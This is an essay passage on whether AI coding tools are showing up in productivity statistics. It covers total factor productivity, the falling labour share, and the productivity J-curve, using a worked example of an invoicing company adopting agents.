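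Output per hour also rises when companies give workers more equipment, whether or not anyone uses it well. Economists therefore calculate *total factor productivity*, which compares output with the labour and capital used to produce it. It grew only 0.8% in 2025, and BLS reports that its growth had slowed for two years in a row. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search company, puts the 2024 figure at 1.5% and suggests that heavy investment in software may be raising output per hour without an equal rise in efficiency. BLS uses software investment as a proxy for AI adoption, but much of that investment is unrelated to AI.

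The official figures are more informative about who has been receiving the gains, but they don't show which technology produced them. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Profits per unit of output at non-financial companies were 18.7% higher than a year earlier. Companies as a whole were evidently not passing all the gains on to customers, although the non-financial group includes the chip and cloud companies that sell AI to the rest.

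### The case for a delay

The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson proposed a reason for such delays in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To benefit from a major new technology, firms first have to train people, reorganise work and rewrite procedures. Statisticians count the hours that go into this but not the value of what the firm has learned, so productivity looks lower than it is.

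Suppose the invoicing company has ten developers, whose work normally brings in 100 a year. In the first year with agents, two of them only write tests, tidy old code and work out how to use the agents. The other eight bring in 80, so measured productivity falls by 20%. The company has also produced preparation worth 20, but this doesn't appear in its accounts. Two years later all ten are back on the product, and because of the preparation they bring in 120 for the same hours. Measured productivity is now 20% above its original level, which overstates the gain because part of it is a return on the earlier, unrecorded investment.

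Measured growth dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level after correcting for unrecorded investment around computers and software. DORA also expects a J-curve inside teams, but its claim is that delivery itself gets worse before it gets better.

If the argument holds for coding tools, firms that invest most in testing, review and training should look worst at first and gain most later. More of the extra code should also become finished work the longer a firm has had the tools. Chen and Stratton's November revision raised their estimate for resolved issues, which is slight evidence for the second prediction, but better models could explain the rise just as well as experience with the tools.

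A dip alone is no evidence for the argument, because a useless tool would also cause one. The invoicing company would still have earned 80 in its first year if its two developers had been wasting their time, and the difference would appear only once they went back to working on the product. Executives' forecasts for 2026 to 2028 give dates by which gains should appear. Baslandze and colleagues' respondents expected the calculated gain in revenue per worker to triple within a year, from 0.6% to 1.8%, so their answers for 2026 will show whether the delay is as short as they thought.
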